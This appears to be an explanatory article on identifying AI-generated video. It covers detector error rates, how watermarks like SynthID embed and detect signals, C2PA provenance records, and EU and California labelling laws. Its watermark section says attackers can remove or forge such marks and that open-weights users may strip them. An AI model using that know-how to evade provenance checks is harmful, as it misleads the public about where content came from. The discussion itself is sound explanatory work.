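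People would do badly at this too. If the Reddit group's error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 80 of the 100 fakes but also flag roughly 3,280 genuine clips as fake, so only 2.4% of the clips it flagged would be fake.

A detector could still be useful as a first check. With the assumed figures, it would flag 590 of 10,000 clips, and a person could then look for the original source of each. Treating a warning as proof would be a mistake, especially if the website planned to remove the clip or punish whoever posted it.

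### Can a watermark name the source?

A watermark avoids much of the guessing because the AI system's developer puts a signal into every picture. Google does this with SynthID, the watermark in Veo 3 videos.

To add a simple watermark, software could use a secret key to divide the 921,600 pixels of a 1,280 × 720 frame at random into two equal groups. It would then make every pixel in one group brighter by one level out of 256 and every pixel in the other darker by one level, a change too small to see. To check a frame later, software with the same key compares the average brightness of the two groups. In an unmarked frame, the averages usually differ by only about a tenth of a level, assuming the brightness of individual pixels typically varies by about 50 levels. The watermark makes them differ by about two levels, roughly 20 times as much.

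Developers of commercial watermarks often train one neural network to hide a signal in a picture and another to find it after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. This use of AI fits Lucas's claim better than an ordinary database would, but the second network finds the signal because a company chose to put it there.

A watermark can be strong evidence that a particular company's system made or altered a picture. It could also carry a number that the company can match to a customer's account. But the public can't tell from the watermark who that customer was unless the company reveals it.

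A missing watermark proves very little, because the picture may be real or may come from a company that doesn't use watermarks. Someone running an open-weights model on their own computer may be able to delete the part that adds the watermark. Heavy editing can also damage it. Elmas cites research in which attackers who fully understood how such a watermark worked could remove or forge it more than 80% of the time. Forgery is more worrying than removal, since someone could add an AI company's watermark to a genuine recording and then dismiss the recording as fake.

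### What does a provenance record prove?

The best-known provenance records are Content Credentials, which follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. They don't involve analyzing the picture itself.

When a camera or AI system that supports the standard makes a file, its software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's contents. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash. The software records what made the file, attaches the hash and signs both with a secret digital key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. If an editor then crops the picture in software that supports the standard, that software adds its own signed entry and links it to the earlier one.

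This method uses ordinary cryptography and needs no AI. It is also the best of the three at showing where something came from, because the record can list a camera, an AI system or an editing program. It can also list a person who chooses to be named.

However, the signature proves only that the key holder made the statement, not that the statement is true. If somebody films a screen showing an AI video, the camera can correctly record that it filmed something, but the record will still mislead people about the scene.

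Records are also easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and some websites remove the record from uploaded pictures. A watermark can help by carrying a number that leads to a copy of the record stored elsewhere. But many cameras and programs don't produce records at all, so a missing record isn't evidence of AI.

Provenance records are more useful for supporting genuine footage than for catching fakes, because a news photographer has a good reason to keep the record and a forger will leave it off.

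It is easier for a studio to disclose that a film used AI than for viewers to detect it. Netflix, for example, knows which of its titles used AI and could publish a list.

### What do the new labelling laws require?

The European Union's AI Act has required companies to disclose AI-made content since 2 August 2026. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation, explains that AI systems must mark the text, images, video and audio they generate in a form other software can read. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, reports that the rules also cover companies that use AI to make authentic-looking content. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm alert, says this didn't change the disclosure rules.

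Companies with AI systems on sale before August had until 2 December to start marking what those systems produce. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 2 December, the EU also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

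Enforcement of the EU's rules on marking AI content has barely started. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that Poland was the first member country to finish setting up a national enforcement office, which opened on 28 October and can inspect companies, fine them and order them to stop using a system. It also reports that the EU hasn't finished its common technical standards for marks and detection, so companies must mark their output before they know exactly how to do it.

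The Act leaves filmmakers a lot of room. It exempts AI that only assists with editing and doesn't substantially change the original, which might cover a small correction to an actor's accent. A filmmaker who uses a deepfake in a clearly artistic or fictional work must disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A line in the credits may be enough, so the law is unlikely to put "made with AI" on every film poster. Only things that resemble real people, places, objects or events count as deepfakes, so a generated monster probably needs no notice to viewers.

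The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool that people can use to check whether the provider's own system made or altered a picture, video or recording. The California Legislature later amended the act to move its starting date from January to 2 August 2026, a date the National Law Review also gives.

Under this system, a negative result from one company's tool means only that the tool found no evidence of that company's AI. Someone checking a suspicious video might have to try Google's tool, then ByteDance's, and still not know whether an open-weights model made it. The tool also has to report information about the AI system, which is different from identifying the user.

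From 1 January 2027, large online platforms in California will have to look for provenance records and show users what they find. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) explains that the records can include whether AI made or changed the content, the name of the system or device, and any digital signature. Platforms will have to let people view or download this information instead of removing it. The amendment also covers makers of cameras and recording devices, starting in 2028. If platforms comply, records will survive sharing more often, but a record that someone removed before uploading the file will still be missing.

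### Would AI be regulating itself?

Suppose a criminal uses AI to make a video of an actor recommending a fake investment. A platform's software finds a watermark from a company's video model. The company looks up the account used to make the video, and a court orders it to give the police the customer's name. Prosecutors then have to show that this customer made the video and that doing so was illegal.

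AI's only part in this was recognising the watermark. A legislature wrote the law, the company kept the account records and handed them over, and the police and a court did the rest. If the customer lives abroad, the police may also need help from another government. If the criminal used an open-weights model at home and removed the watermark, the investigation may never get past the first step.

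"Self-regulation" is therefore a poor name for what Lucas describes. Regulation requires deciding what is allowed and acting when someone breaks the rules, and Lucas leaves both to people. His answer would need more government than his critics' headlines suggest.

AI companies could regulate themselves by agreeing to mark their output without a law. Some were using watermarks before August. But a company that marks its videos may worry about losing customers to one that doesn't, and a legal requirement reduces that worry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its AI system, Claude, as the EU rules took effect. The timing suggests that the law was part of the reason.

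Punishing someone also requires much stronger evidence than flagging a clip as suspicious. If only 95 of 590 warnings are right, a website can still reasonably ask someone to check them all, but a court that punished all 590 people would punish 495 who had done nothing wrong. A signed record or a company's account data would be stronger evidence, though people can forge watermarks and share accounts.

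Lucas wants people to be "recognised" for whatever they do, but he doesn't mention that this could endanger some of them. Ash Koosha could put his name to *Dreams of Violets* because he lives in London, but someone who made a similar film inside Iran might be in danger if the file identified them. A system could avoid this by naming the AI model publicly and keeping the user's identity private, but then someone has to decide which governments can ask for that identity.

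Most complaints about AI in film aren't about fakes. An accurate label could show that a studio had generated an actor's face, but not whether she had agreed or how much she had earned. An illustrator who learns which model made a picture still doesn't know whether its developers trained it on her work. A label also wouldn't settle Disney and Universal's lawsuit against Midjourney, which is mainly about permission.
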